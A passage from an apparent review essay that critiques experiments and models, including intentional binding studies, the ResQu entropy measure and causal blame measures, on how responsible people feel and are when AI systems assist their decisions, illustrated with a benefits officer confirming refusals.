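The paper's labels also don't quite match the statements that participants rated. Its main measure is called "moral responsibility", but the statement was "I was responsible for the crash of the drone", which doesn't mention morality. The causation score combines "I caused the drone to crash" with two statements about whether the person could have avoided or prevented the crash. The officer with the forged file would agree with the first statement and disagree with the other two, and the resulting middling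 score would reflect neither answer. Participants also answered questions about how far they were to blame and how far they deserved punishment. Those questions come closer to measuring moral responsibility, but the paper doesn't report the answers.

The results for other parties are less clear. Participants' ratings of the developer's responsibility did not differ significantly between groups. According to the abstract, their ratings of the AI system's responsibility did not differ significantly either, but the results section reports a small, significant difference between the one-action and six-action groups, accounting for about 4% of the variation.

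*Give Me a Choice* also reports how the restriction felt during the task. After the first trial, the six-action group rated its autonomy about 0.45 points higher on the seven-point scale than the one-action group did. After the ninth trial, still before the impossible one, the gap was nearly 0.9 points. The one-action group also found the work less meaningful than the two-action and six-action groups did. Perceived meaning is probably the experiment's closest measure of forward-looking felt responsibility, but it is not very close, since people can find a task pointless and still feel bound to do it properly. A third paper, *AI Support in Safety-Critical Tasks* (Faas, Uth and colleagues, 2026), uses the same 274 people, so the three papers count as one experiment and agreement between them is not replication.

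### Two readings of the result

The researchers conclude that people feel responsible as long as they have some meaningful choice, and that removing ineffective options doesn't reduce this feeling until no choice is left. The results fit this conclusion, since felt responsibility dropped only when the last alternative disappeared. If it depended on how much room the AI system left for the person's own contribution, it should have declined gradually as the number of actions fell from six to four to two. However, the researchers chose the sample size to detect a medium-sized effect, so they could have missed a gentle decline.

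A more modest reading is that people with one selectable action had less control and correctly said so. "I was responsible for the crash" can mean "the crash was my doing", and ratings of causation also fell. If so, these people may have cared about the drone as much as anyone else, and the experiment shows nothing about their willingness to answer for the outcome.

I don't think the larger effect on responsibility than on causation is strong evidence against this. It could mean that something besides perceived causation changed, but the causation score is a blend. A person with one selectable action can still agree that they caused the crash, since they pressed the button, and this would make the difference in causation scores between groups look smaller.

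The word "correctly" needs qualifying, because nobody in any group could have saved the tenth drone in the impossible trial. People with several actions were no more able to prevent that crash than people with one, yet they felt more responsible for it. Their mistake was reasonable, because they had been less accurate in the earlier trials. Many of them had already crashed drones by choosing badly and could easily suppose that they had done it again. People in the one-action group who had followed the AI system throughout were seeing its recommendation fail for the first time. The ratings may reflect these different histories as well as the number of actions on the final screen, and at most they follow the control that people believed they had.

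A small change to the experiment would help separate the readings. After the crash, the researchers could tell everyone that no action would have prevented it, and then ask how responsible they feel. If the people who had a choice still felt more responsible, a belief that they could have prevented the crash would not explain the difference. The researchers could also ask about guilt, or see who volunteers to write an explanation for the drone's owner. Until someone runs such a test, the deflationary reading seems safer. The experiment shows that people report less responsibility when they have no alternative, but not that they stop regarding the outcome as theirs to answer for. A similar problem arises when researchers ask people to rate their control alongside an artificial partner and then draw conclusions about responsibility from those ratings.

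### Pseudo-choices

The researchers warn that if people feel responsible whenever they have a choice, designers may be tempted to add a pseudo-choice, an on-screen option that gives the person no real chance of improving the outcome. The one-action group already had something like this, since participants could reject every action, but doing nothing would not have saved the drone.

*Don't blame me* draws on *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, in which Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) argue that a person overseeing an AI system is effective only if they have the causal power to change what happens, enough access to the relevant knowledge, self-control (including the ability to stay attentive), and the right intentions. An option that gives the person no causal power does not make the oversight effective. *Don't blame me* concludes that oversight based on such pseudo-choices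 should not satisfy legal requirements such as those in the European Union's AI Act, and that the person should not be made a scapegoat when something goes wrong.

They also write that oversight would become ineffective if an AI system left one suitable action and one unsuitable one. Taken literally, this describes their own two-action group, in which only one action saved the drone. The difference must be whether the person can easily see which action is unsuitable. Choosing between two plausible actions requires some judgement, even if only one works, but rejecting an obviously absurd action requires almost none. The wrong actions in the experiment were tempting, so it did not test whether adding an absurd one would raise felt responsibility. If adding one did, a designer could make people feel more responsible without giving them any more control.

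The benefits officer can confirm or overturn each decision, which is a real choice if there is time to read the file. An officer with only fifteen seconds per file can still stop a wrongful refusal, but cannot tell which refusals are wrongful. That officer might well report feeling responsible, as people with two actions did in the drone experiment, and the benefits agency could mistake that answer for evidence that someone had checked the file.

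## Experiments that measure more than one notion with an artificial partner

Many researchers who study work with machines assume that felt responsibility depends on the feeling of agency. If so, an officer who barely feels that a click was their own act will also feel less responsible for what it does to the family, and researchers can measure one feeling and infer the other. In *Fire! Do Not Fire!*, Salatino, Prevel and colleagues (2023) say intentional binding is preferable to asking people how responsible they feel, because social desirability and other biases can affect the answers. An officer who says "I take full responsibility" may indeed just be giving the expected answer. But intentional binding can replace the question only if it varies with felt responsibility.

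An experiment can test the assumption that binding tracks felt responsibility by changing the artificial partner and measuring both. If the assumption holds, felt responsibility should fall in the people whose binding weakens and stay the same when binding does not change. The judgement of agency connects the two measures, because people usually feel responsible for things they believe they caused. Most experiments with machines compare binding only with this judgement, so they do not test whether felt responsibility changes with it.

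### When automation lowers both measures

The strongest support comes from a flight simulator. Berberian, Sarrazin and colleagues (2012), in *Automation Technology and Sense of Control*, had thirteen people from the French aerospace lab, none of them expert at controlling aircraft, supervise a simulated flight. Whenever another aircraft blocked the route, someone or something had to choose a new heading, set it with a scroll wheel and press a button to engage it. There were four levels of automation:

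- The participant did all three.
- The system chose the heading, and the participant set and engaged it.
- The system chose and set the heading, and the participant engaged it.
- The system did everything while the participant watched.

A message 750, 1,500 or 2,250 ms later showed whether the conflict was resolved, and participants estimated the delay. After each block of nine trials, they rated from 0 to 3 how strongly they felt that they had caused the manoeuvre. With each step up in automation, the delay estimates grew longer, which means less binding, and the causation ratings fell. Berberian and colleagues also correlated the two measures across the four levels for each participant and found an average correlation of −0.84.

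The third level closely resembles the benefits officer's job. Participants pressed the same button at three of the four levels, so a missing movement can't explain the differences among those three. But participants who had just chosen and set a heading had been busier than those who were waiting to press a button, and this could affect how they estimated time. Automation made no significant difference at the shortest delay.

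The experiment shows that automation affects both measures, but the correlation between them does not show that people's ratings depend on their feeling of agency. The correlation rests on four points per person, and each measure moved steadily in one direction as automation rose. Any two quantities that do this will correlate strongly, and the amount of work the participant did would probably have correlated with the ratings just as well. The experiment also included no question about responsibility. A participant who only pressed the button could rate their causal role as small and still think that they would have to answer for a collision.

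### Giving a computer an instruction

The game in which a computer carries out a player's command comes from the second of two experiments by Didion and colleagues. Fifty people played it online, and the analysis covers 47. Sometimes the player gave a specific command by choosing the direction with an arrow key, and at other times they pressed the space bar and the computer chose at random. The computer's voice came 300 to 700 ms after the key press, and 200 to 600 ms later the character moved left or right and gained or lost ten points.

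On each trial, players estimated either the time from their key press to the voice or the time from the voice to the movement. After 18 trials, they rated from 0 to 4 how much they had caused the character's movement. Their estimates were about 42 ms too short for the first interval and about 31 ms too long for the second, although the second figure did not differ significantly from zero (p = .059). Didion and colleagues conclude that players felt agency over the computer's response but not over the final movement. Yet players mostly said that they had caused the movement when they had chosen the direction, and that they had not when they had pressed the space bar.

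The difference between the two intervals is hard to interpret because the first began with the player's own key press and the second with a voice the player only heard. Without a passive-movement baseline, the physical movement of pressing the key could alone explain the difference. The second interval also ran between two things the computer did, whereas the rating was about the link between the player and the later movement. Nobody estimated the time from the key press to that movement.

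Zero is also an awkward reference point, because Didion and colleagues analysed the residuals from a regression that removed the influence of each interval's true length. In an ordinary regression the residuals average zero over the whole dataset, so if the average for one of two intervals is negative, the other will tend to be positive. They report that the raw errors in their first experiment showed a similar pattern. Even so, it is safer to conclude that the two intervals differed than that binding was absent from the second.

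The comparison between specific and general commands is more informative. Players pressed a key in both cases, and choosing the direction considerably raised their causation ratings, a measure of the judgement of agency. It did not significantly change their estimates of either interval, which were used to measure binding. The scores varied widely between people (with a standard deviation of about 100 ms), so the experiment could have missed a small effect on binding.

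The ratings were sensible, because pressing the space bar started the character moving but did not determine its direction, and players seem to have taken the question to be about direction. The question was about causation, however, and a player who loses ten points in a game has very little to answer for. Didion and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not apply to instructions with serious consequences.

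### A computer that moves the person's hand

The experiment in *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* shows a much larger gap between binding and judgement. 46 students sat in pairs, and each held a motorised arm that moved a cursor towards one of two virtual buttons. Students controlled the cursor alone in some blocks and shared control with their partner or a computer program in others. The program picked a button at random and pulled the student's hand towards it. A tone sounded 300, 500 or 700 ms after the button went down, and students estimated the delay.

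At the end, students rated their agency in each condition from −3 to +3. The averages were 2.57 when they chose alone, 0.24 with the other student and −2.24 with the computer, which they knew had done the choosing. Their estimates of the time between the button press and the tone did not differ significantly overall. Averaged over the three delays for the 41 students in the analysis, the estimates were about 495 ms alone, 518 ms with the other student and 488 ms with the computer, though they bunched more towards the middle when control was shared.

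The likely explanation is that the arm movement and the feel of the button were alike in all three conditions. If so, a binding score would be a poor guide to how an AI recommendation affects the officer, because the officer's hand makes the same movement whoever made the decision. The study did not measure felt responsibility, but if the students had been choosing which family to refuse, they would probably not have felt equally responsible for the computer's choices and their own.

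### A partner who could act instead

Le, Burke and Bayliss (2026), in *Working with an Online Artificial Partner*, found that binding and judgement can change in opposite directions. Participants watched a circle grow and pressed the space bar to stop it. The longer they waited, the fewer points they lost, but they lost the most if the circle turned red. They did this alone or with "Bobby", a smiling emoji introduced as a virtual partner who could also stop the circle. Bobby was a program set to respond on 30% of trials. A tone immediately followed each key press, and the circle changed colour up to about a second later. Participants held down the space bar to reproduce the interval between the tone and the colour change, then rated their control over the outcome from 1 to 100. The analysis included only trials on which the participant had acted.

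| | Reproduced interval as a share of the true one | Rated control |
|---|---|---|
| First experiment (123 people), alone | 0.98 | 68.7 |
| First experiment, with Bobby | 0.91 | 63.5 |
| Second experiment (102 people), alone | 0.89 | 71.6 |
| Second experiment, with Bobby | 0.84 | 62.0 |

A smaller share means more binding, so people showed more binding with Bobby, although they reported less control. Over both experiments, the data favoured a difference in control by more than a thousand to one, but a difference in binding by only about three to one.

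The second experiment also included a condition in which Bobby watched but could not act. Control ratings were then about as high as when people worked alone. Binding, at 0.87, did not differ significantly from either of the other conditions. Le and colleagues conclude that both effects depend on the partner being able to act, but this is well supported only for control.

Le and colleagues suggest that binding increased because pressing was more of a choice with Bobby. Participants working alone had to press or take the full loss, whereas with Bobby they could leave it to the partner. This explanation fits earlier evidence that free choice increases binding. The results could also reflect when people pressed. Bobby stepped in only when the circle had passed 80% of its maximum size, and so took trials on which the participant had waited. The remaining trials may have involved earlier presses,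 which cost more points, and people saw their losses before they rated their control. Le and colleagues checked whether the results depended on how often people acted, but this does not settle whether they depended on how early people acted.

Bobby was a possible substitute for the participant rather than an assistant. The nearest equivalent at the benefits agency would be a system that might process a claim if the officer left it in the queue. A system that recommends a refusal doesn't give the officer a new way to leave the work to someone else, and it may make them feel they have less choice. It could therefore reduce binding, if Le and colleagues' explanation is right.

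They treat the lower control ratings as a sign of diffused responsibility, the tendency of people to feel less responsible when others could also act. But they asked only about control, and felt responsibility could differ from it here. Someone who steps in when a partner could have done so may feel especially responsible for the result. The control ratings should also be read with care, because in the first experiment people gave an average of 32 out of 100 after only watching a circle stop by itself.

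### When researchers ask about responsibility

The pilot study by Salatino and colleagues comes closest to testing the whole assumption. In it, 31 cadets at Belgium's Royal Military Academy played drone operators. A grid on the screen showed groups of ten allies and, on most trials, one enemy. Attacking killed the enemy but could also kill nearby allies, while holding fire let the enemy kill five allies. In the morally hard trials, an attack put between 10 and 30 allies at a 10% to 50% risk of death. With 20 allies at a 20% risk, for example, attacking would kill four allies on average, one fewer than holding fire.

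Each cadet worked through three blocks with increasing assistance. With the least assistance, the system marked the area in which allies were in danger. With more, it also displayed the level of risk on a scale. With the most, it recommended either attacking or not attacking, whichever had the lower expected loss. A tone sounded 200, 500 or 800 ms after the cadet confirmed a choice, and the cadet estimated the delay. After each block, cadets rated from −100 to 100 how responsible they felt for their decisions.

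Average felt responsibility fell from 84 to 72 to 59 as assistance increased, though the drop from 72 to 59 was not significant by itself. Salatino and colleagues had expected binding to fall as well, but it did not change significantly (p = .495). Unlike the game and the circle task, this experiment compares how binding and felt responsibility respond to the same change in the machine.

Because of a programming flaw, the three delays may not have been equally common in each type of trial. This should not affect the result, because each block as a whole contained every delay 15 times. The small sample matters more, since 31 cadets may be too few to detect a modest change in binding. Salatino and colleagues also suggest that the levels of assistance may have been too similar to affect binding. But the difference between them was large enough to lower felt responsibility by 25 points, and if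 binding doesn't change when felt responsibility falls that much, it can't be used as a substitute for the rating.

A defender of the assumption could better reply that the cadets' feeling of agency over their decisions may have weakened without binding to the tone capturing it. The tone sounded after every choice, whether the cadet attacked or held fire, so binding measured the link between a key press and an arbitrary sound, whereas the rating was about decisions that put lives at risk. This reply would preserve the idea that felt responsibility depends on the feeling of agency, but it would not justify using binding to measure either. The officer's case has the same problem, because the screen changes after a click whether the officer has confirmed the refusal or overturned it.

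As in the delivery-drone experiment, the cadets may also have given lower ratings only because they made less of the decision themselves, and they might feel no less answerable if allies died.

A later experiment, *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* (2025), also had cadets play drone operators, either without AI support, with an aggressive AI system or with a conservative one. According to its abstract, the implicit sense of agency increased in morally challenging situations, and felt responsibility decreased during interaction with both AI systems. The first result concerns the type of situation and the second concerns the AI systems, so they do not necessarily show that binding increased as responsibility decreased.

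However, the two results come from different comparisons. Binding was higher in hard trials than in easy ones, and cadets felt less responsible with AI support than without it. Both could be true even if the two measures always rose and fell together, because cadets might also feel more responsible in hard trials, and binding might also fall with AI support. The experiment would need both results for the same comparison to show that the measures diverge, and the abstract mentions no change in binding with AI support.

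The pilot cannot show how responsible cadets felt in hard trials, because they rated their responsibility once per block and each block mixed hard and easy trials. Its binding result was also the reverse of the later one, with weaker binding when the choice was harder. Cadets underestimated the delay by 119 ms in the hard trials and by about 146 ms in the others. The programming flaw is relevant to this comparison, and the later result may be more reliable. But binding is not yet a good basis for claims about moral decisions, because such similar tasks have produced opposite results.

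Ratings of control and responsibility seem to agree more often. In *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution*, 300 people each read one of three versions of a legal decision made with an AI system. From the lowest to the highest level of AI involvement, average control fell from 5.1 to 3.3 on a seven-point scale, and human responsibility fell from 5.6 to 3.9. This agreement is not very surprising, because the scenarios described how much authority the human had. The delivery-drone experiment by Faas and colleagues found changes in the same direction for causation and responsibility in an actual task. Neither result is evidence about the feeling of agency.

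### Responsibility without a movement

Caspar and colleagues' experiment on orders had no artificial partner, but it is relevant to people who act by instructing one. Thirty-six women, in groups of three, took turns as commander, agent and victim. The agent could press a key to give the victim a painful electric shock for a small payment. In one condition the agent chose freely while the commander watched, and in the other the commander decided and gave the orders. Both the commander and the agent estimated the time between the key press and a tone.

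The two measures agreed for agents but not for commanders. Agents' average estimate rose from 437 ms when they chose freely to 487 ms under orders, and their felt responsibility fell from 89% to 41%. Commanders rated their responsibility at 81.5%, nearly as high as free agents did, but their estimates were almost the same whether they gave the orders (477 ms) or only watched (475 ms).

Giving orders had no detectable effect on commanders' estimates, probably because they never touched the key. (They didn't rate their responsibility for merely watching, but it is unlikely to have also been about 80%.) An officer who sets a rule and leaves is in a similar position, as is anyone who tells an AI system what to do and leaves it to work. Binding could miss most of what such people feel responsible for, and their felt responsibility matters at least as much as that of someone who presses the last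 button.

### Binding as a personal trait

People who generally have a stronger feeling of agency might still take responsibility more seriously than others. *Sense of agency predicts severity of moral judgments* (Spaccasassi, Cenka and colleagues, 2023) looked for such a link in an online pilot with 70 people, mostly students. Participants pressed a button that produced a sound, estimated the delay and said whether they or the computer had caused the sound. They then watched short clips in which one person hurt another on purpose, hurt someone by accident or did no harm, and rated how permissible the action was.

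People who gave shorter time estimates after their own button presses judged accidental harm more strictly (r = .32). People who more readily said that they had caused the sound also judged it more strictly, and saw more malice in it. Neither measure was linked to judgments of intentional harm or harmless actions. Spaccasassi and colleagues infer that people who feel more responsible for their own actions judge the actions of others more strictly.

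This correlation uses raw time estimates rather than binding scores, so a short estimate may only mean that someone tends to underestimate time. People in this study underestimated the delay by 164 ms on average even when they had pressed nothing. Spaccasassi and colleagues also calculated a binding index by subtracting each person's errors in a condition where the button went down by itself, and they report no significant correlation between that index and any moral rating.

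The binding index correlated weakly with agency ratings (r = .204). The reported p-value of .045 fits a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give about .09. More importantly, participants in this study never rated their own responsibility. Judging a stranger's accident harshly is different from feeling responsible for putting right one's own mistake, and some people do the first much more readily. The result gives little reason to treat an officer's binding score as a sign of conscience, though it may deserve a larger study.

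### What a direct test would need

None of these experiments measures binding, the judgement of agency and felt responsibility separately for the same change in the artificial partner. The imagined binding study at the benefits agency could do so if it added a passive finger movement as a baseline and asked officers two separate questions after each claim, one about how far they had caused the result and one about how far it was theirs to answer for. If felt responsibility depends on the feeling of agency, the officers whose binding falls most when they use the system should also show the largest fall in felt responsibility.

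That would still be a correlation. To test the causal claim, the researchers could keep the decision the same and weaken only the feeling of agency, for example by making the screen respond half a second late. If the assumption is correct, officers with a slow screen would feel less responsible for the family. That seems unlikely, at least for a serious decision, but none of the experiments described here tested it.

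In the table, a blank cell means that the study offers no such measure.

| Study | What changed | Feeling of agency (time estimates) | Judgement of agency (ratings) | Felt responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Berberian and colleagues | More automation | Fell | Fell | |
| Didion and colleagues | Specific instead of general command | No significant change | Rose | |
| *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* | Computer shared control of the cursor | No significant change | Fell | |
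| Le and colleagues | Partner could also act | Rose (weak evidence) | Fell | |
| Salatino and colleagues | More AI assistance | No significant change | | Fell |
| *Influence of AI behavior on human moral decisions, agency, and responsibility* | Two separate comparisons | Rose in morally hard trials | | Fell with AI support |
| Caspar and colleagues (human partners) | Commander gave orders instead of watching | No significant change | | High when giving orders, not rated for watching |
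| Spaccasassi and colleagues (no partner) | Nothing; compared individuals | Shorter raw estimates went with stricter judgement of others | Higher ratings went with stricter judgement of others | |

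## How much the person contributed to the decision

The cadets who felt less responsible when an AI system advised them may have been right, if the system had taken over part of the decision. To find out, researchers need a measure of contribution that does not rely on how responsible people feel. In *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2018) propose using the share of the variation in a person's choices that the system's output cannot account for.

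### The model applied to the officer

The model uses entropy, a measure of how unpredictable something is. If an officer refuses every claim, the next choice is certain and its entropy is 0 bits. If the officer refuses half of all claims in no discernible pattern, the next choice is as unpredictable as a coin toss and its entropy is 1 bit. The entropy of a choice X is H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x), where p(x) is the proportion of cases in which option x is chosen.

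With X as the person's choice and Y as the system's output, the person's contribution is

Resp(X) = H(X|Y) / H(X)

H(X|Y) is the conditional entropy, which measures how unpredictable the choice remains to someone who knows the system's output. The score is 0 if the output makes the choice fully predictable and 1 if it doesn't help predict the choice.

Suppose the officer decides 100 files. The system recommends refusing 40 and paying 60, and the officer follows it in 90% of each kind.

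| | Officer refuses | Officer pays | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| System recommends refusal | 36 | 4 | 40 |
| System recommends payment | 6 | 54 | 60 |
| Total | 42 | 58 | 100 |

1. The system's recommendations split 40 to 60, so H(Y) = 0.971 bits.
2. The officer's choices split 42 to 58, so H(X) = 0.981 bits.
3. The four combinations (36, 4, 6 and 54) give the joint entropy, H(X,Y) = 1.440 bits.
4. H(X|Y) = H(X,Y) − H(Y) = 0.469 bits, and 0.469 / 0.981 = 0.48.

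Some of Douer and Meyer's later papers mistakenly print H(X,Y) − H(X) in the numerator. In this example, that would give 0.47, which is close enough to the correct value that the error could go unnoticed.

An officer who follows the system in 99% of each kind of file has a conditional entropy of 0.081 bits and scores only 0.08. The drop is steep because entropy depends on how predictable the choices are, and a few departures make them much less predictable. The first officer departed from the system only ten times in 100 decisions, so a score of 0.48 doesn't mean that officer made 48 of them.

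The score also depends on which files the officer handles. If only the recommended refusals reach the officer and the agency pays the other 60 claims automatically, an officer who overturns one refusal in ten scores 0.20 over the 100 files. But the score is the same whether a refusal needs the officer's click or goes ahead unless the officer stops it, as long as the officer makes the same choices.

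The model can also predict how much a perfectly rational person would contribute. This depends mainly on how much better or worse the person is than the system at telling the two kinds of case apart. Douer and Meyer express this ability as a sensitivity, the distance between the averages of the two kinds of case in standard deviations. In their main example, the rational contribution falls below 20% once the system's sensitivity is more than double the person's. It is 40% to 60% if the person and the system are equally good, and 60% to 80% if they are equally poor, because a poor system adds little to what the person can see.

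### What people contributed in the laboratory

Douer and Meyer tested these predictions on 60 students, who played quality inspectors in a factory. On each trial, a student saw a rectangle and decided whether it came from a group of mostly longer rectangles (defective items) or mostly shorter ones (intact items). The groups overlapped, so nobody could always be right. A red or green square showed an automated system's classification. Students gained a point for a correct answer, lost one for rejecting an intact item and lost two for accepting a defective one.

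Half the students did a hard version of the task, with a large overlap, and half did an easier one. Each student did 100 trials with a weak system (right about 69% of the time) and 100 with a strong system (right about 87% of the time). An ideal observer working alone would have matched the weak system's accuracy in the hard version and the strong system's in the easier one.

The theoretical contribution is how much a perfectly rational student who knows the system's accuracy would contribute. The measured contribution is based on the choices students made.

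| Task | System | Theoretical (optimal) contribution | Measured contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | Weak | 69% | 77% |
| Hard | Strong | 12% | 46% |
| Easy | Weak | 87% | 85% |
| Easy | Strong | 47% | 60% |

The largest gap appeared when students with the hard task used the strong system. A rational student would have followed it in about 98 of 100 trials. A score of 46% is roughly what the benefits officer gets by following nine recommendations in ten. These students' extra contribution made their results worse, because the students and the system together had a sensitivity of 2.0, while the system alone had 2.3. They would have done better to ignore the rectangles and copy the colour of the square.

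Douer and Meyer think these students overestimated their own ability and trusted the system too little. That fits the finding that the students adjusted their standards to the red and green signals much less than they should have. But some of the excess may come from inconsistency, because a student who judges the same rectangle differently from one trial to the next also becomes less predictable. The students with the easy task and the weak system gave the system almost exactly the right weight, so too little trust can't explain why their combined sensitivity was only 2.1, below the 2.3 that the rectangles alone allowed.

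A second experiment, with 30 new students, kept the hard task and the strong system but added a version of the system set to different priorities. This version caught 99.6% of defective items but also flagged 65% of intact ones. The optimal contribution rose from 12% with the ordinary version to 73% with this one, and the measured contribution rose from 43% to 85%. A benefits agency might set its system to miss almost no ineligible claims. An officer who cared more about wrongful refusals should then overturn many of its recommendations, even if the system were much better than the officer at telling eligible claims from ineligible ones.

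Across the six conditions in the two experiments, the theoretically optimal and measured contributions correlated at 0.98. The model therefore predicts well when people will contribute more or less, but the amounts differed, with optimal values ranging from 12% to 87% and measured ones only from 43% to 85%. The prediction was furthest off when the system was much better than the person, which is likely to be common as AI systems improve.

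### How closely ratings followed contribution

After working with each system, the students rated from 1 to 7 whether they had used its indications, whether they had relied on it more than on themselves, and whether they could have done as well without it. Douer and Meyer reversed the first two ratings, averaged all three, and called the result "subjective responsibility". None of the questions mentions responsibility, so the score is best understood as the students' judgement of their own contribution.

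Students' ratings of their own contribution closely followed their measured contribution, with a correlation of 0.943 across the six conditions. For the hard task, the ratings averaged 4.3 with the weak system and 2.5 with the strong one; for the easy task, they averaged 4.9 and 3.9. Douer and Meyer conclude that people judged their contribution quite accurately.

That conclusion applies to group averages, and six averages are weak evidence of whether any one student's rating matched that student's behaviour. It also means only that ratings and behaviour followed a similar pattern, not that they were at the same level, because a 2.5 on a seven-point scale has no exact equivalent as a percentage, and Douer and Meyer rescaled both measures before comparing them.

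The ratings also seem to have depended on what students thought of the system. In the first experiment, only about 32% of the effect of the theoretical contribution on the ratings went through what students actually contributed. When the analysis included students' opinions of the system and of themselves, their opinion of the system was the most important link between the theoretical contribution and the ratings. This kind of analysis can't prove what caused the ratings, but it suggests that an officer who thinks highly of the software might report contributing very little, even after overturning many of its recommendations.

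The students also rated a different statement about another person, that a human aided by this system "remains responsible for the classification process". Agreement averaged 5.9 with the weak system and, with the strong one, 5.0 among students with the easy task and 4.3 among those with the hard task. After rescaling, these ratings followed a similar pattern to the students' ratings of themselves, and Douer and Meyer conclude that people judge others much as they judge themselves. Yet *Objective and Subjective Responsibility of a Control-Room Worker* (Douer, Redlich and Meyer, 2019) cites the same research as evidence that people attribute more responsibility to others. The unscaled ratings were higher for another person, but that could be because only the question about another person used the word "responsible".

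In a later experiment, *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*, Douer and Meyer (2022) avoided this problem by asking everyone the same questions. They put students in 30 pairs, and one student in each pair did the hard task while the other watched. Those doing the task contributed 81% with the weak system and 49% with the strong one, close to the earlier results.

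| | Rated contribution, weak system | Rated contribution, strong system |
|---|---|---|
| Students doing the task | 4.5 | 2.5 |
| Students watching | 4.2 | 3.1 |

Observers did not give higher ratings overall. They noticed that the person had contributed less with the strong system, but saw a smaller difference than the person did. A manager watching the benefits officer might similarly underestimate how much a better system has reduced the officer's part in the decisions.

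### What the score cannot distinguish

In the model, the person's contribution is everything in their choices that the system's output does not predict, including mistakes and random clicks. Suppose the system makes 100 recommendations, of which four refusals and six payments are wrong. One officer reads every file and overturns exactly those ten. Another picks four refusals and six payments at random and overturns them. Both officers score 0.48, but the first leaves no errors and the second leaves about 18 (nine of the original ten and nine new ones).

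The score can be just as misleading when it is low. An officer who reads every file carefully and agrees with the system 99 times in 100 scores about 0.08, and so does an officer who almost always clicks "confirm" without reading. The score measures only what the person adds beyond the system, and a correct second opinion usually doesn't change the choice. When calculating the optimal values, Douer and Meyer assume that the person and the system use unrelated information. But the officer and the system use the same file, so even an excellent officer will often agree with the system.

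The calculation also assumes that behaviour is stable over time. If the officer reads files in the morning but clicks through them without reading them in the afternoon, a single score for the day will be inaccurate for both periods.

A case from an Israeli dairy shows what else the score omits. An alert in the control room indicates that one of 30 milk tanks is empty and needs flushing with detergent. Douer and colleagues estimate that 99.975% of these alerts are true. Flushing a tank that still contains milk costs 5,040 shekels on average, and checking an empty one costs 750 shekels in lost production. Even if the operator suspects the tank contains milk, the expected loss is about 11 shekels from flushing it and 748 from checking. The best policy is therefore to obey every alert, and an operator who does so contributes nothing to the decision.

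The researchers told five employees about a case in which an operator had obeyed a false alert and ruined a full tank. The one control-room operator among the five thought the operator in the case bore little responsibility for the loss, but the other four held that operator fully responsible. Douer and colleagues call these answers anecdotal, and suggest that the other four made a common error, since observers tend to overlook the constraints on a person's behaviour.

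The four may have had a better reason. In the case they read, the shift manager had filled the tank half an hour earlier, and a full tank normally lasts about four hours. The shift supervisor complained that the operator could have called to ask. An average over all alerts doesn't address that complaint, because one phone call might have shown that this alert was false. Whether the operator should have called depends on the duties of the job and can't be determined from the operator's contribution score.

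### Counterfactual measures and later extensions

Other measures compare what happened with what would have happened otherwise. The counterfactual pivotality model, which Douer and Meyer discuss, gives a person a score of 1/(N+1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change for the person's choice to make a difference. No refusal takes effect without the officer's click, so N is 0 and the officer scores 1. If two officers had both confirmed the refusal and either confirmation was enough, each would score one half. An officer who confirms everything without reading it also scores 1 on this measure, but 0 on the ResQu model.

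Douer and Meyer object that the pivotality model requires a known set of actions and a known outcome, whereas a designer needs an average over future cases. That is a good reason for designers to prefer Douer and Meyer's model, but an investigator looking into one family's refusal knows both the actions and the outcome.

Qi, Schölkopf and Jin (2024), in *Causal Responsibility Attribution for Human-AI Collaboration*, also consider the quality of the outcome. They define an action's "blameworthiness" as the amount by which it raises the probability of a bad outcome, compared with a reference action. If the reference action is following the system, which makes ten errors in 100 files, the officer who overturns files at random scores 0.08 and the careful officer scores 0. The ResQu model, by contrast, treats the two officers alike.

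But the score depends on the reference action. An officer who confirms everything scores 0 if the reference is following the system, and 0.10 if it is reading every file and correcting every error. The second comparison seems more relevant to the family, but to use it we must already assume that the officer should have read the files.

The same difficulty arises in Qi, Schölkopf and Jin's simulation of pneumonia diagnosis from chest X-rays. A weaker classifier played the AI system, and a stronger one played the doctor. The AI system diagnosed an image itself when it was confident and otherwise referred it to the doctor. They found 73 errors that the simulated doctor would have avoided, and they assign these to the AI system and the designer of the referral rule. The simulated doctor would also have made the other 85 errors. They assign it only the two of these that the system had referred,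 and assign the remaining 83 to the system and the designer, although they accept that referral would not have changed the outcome. For those 83 errors, the framework applies a standard for how AI systems should behave instead of measuring causal contribution.

AI systems that write text need a different calculation, because their output is not a simple choice between refusing and paying. In *Measuring Human Contribution in AI-Assisted Content Generation*, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) calculate how improbable the finished text would be, in bits, if the model had no input from the person. The person's share is the proportion of those bits that disappears once the model has the input. An officer's share will usually be small if the officer types a few words and the system produces a full refusal letter, and larger if the officer drafts the letter and the system only polishes it. In 1,500 comparisons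 between pairs of texts, the measure agreed with human judges about 96% of the time, although the researchers used only pairs whose scores differed by more than 0.1.

Douer and Meyer (2023), in *Quantifying Retrospective Human Responsibility in Intelligent Systems*, extend their model to single past events. They replace its single score with two, one for the person's share of the information behind the decision and one for how reasonable the action was. The figures in their example can also be applied to the benefits agency. Suppose the system recommends refusing a claim, and on that evidence alone the claim has a 72% chance of being ineligible. The officer's own reading of the file suggests a chance of only 1%. Combining the two correctly gives 8%, much closer to the officer's estimate, so the officer's share of the information is 79%. The officer pays the claim, which turns out to be ineligible.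 The decision still gets the full score for reasonableness, because paying was clearly the better choice on the evidence.

The new score separates a large contribution from a bad decision, which the original model could not do. However, it calculates what was reasonable from how good or bad the person considers each outcome, so an officer who doesn't care about families losing their income could score well for refusing them. It also takes the person's information as given. An officer who never opens the file knows only the system's recommendation, so their share of the information is 0, and if the system is usually right, confirming the refusal counts as fully reasonable.

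## Moral accountability and the blame that observers assign

The family would not accept that an officer who never opened the file acted reasonably, because the officer should have known what was in it. The experiments on blame can't show whether the family is right, because they measure only the blame that observers assign, not whether the officer is morally accountable.

### Control and knowledge

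Most accounts of blame require that a person helped cause the outcome, controlled what they did, and knew what they were doing. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, combines the control and knowledge conditions, holding a person responsible only if they know the particular facts surrounding the action, can decide freely, and can choose between suitable alternatives based on those facts.

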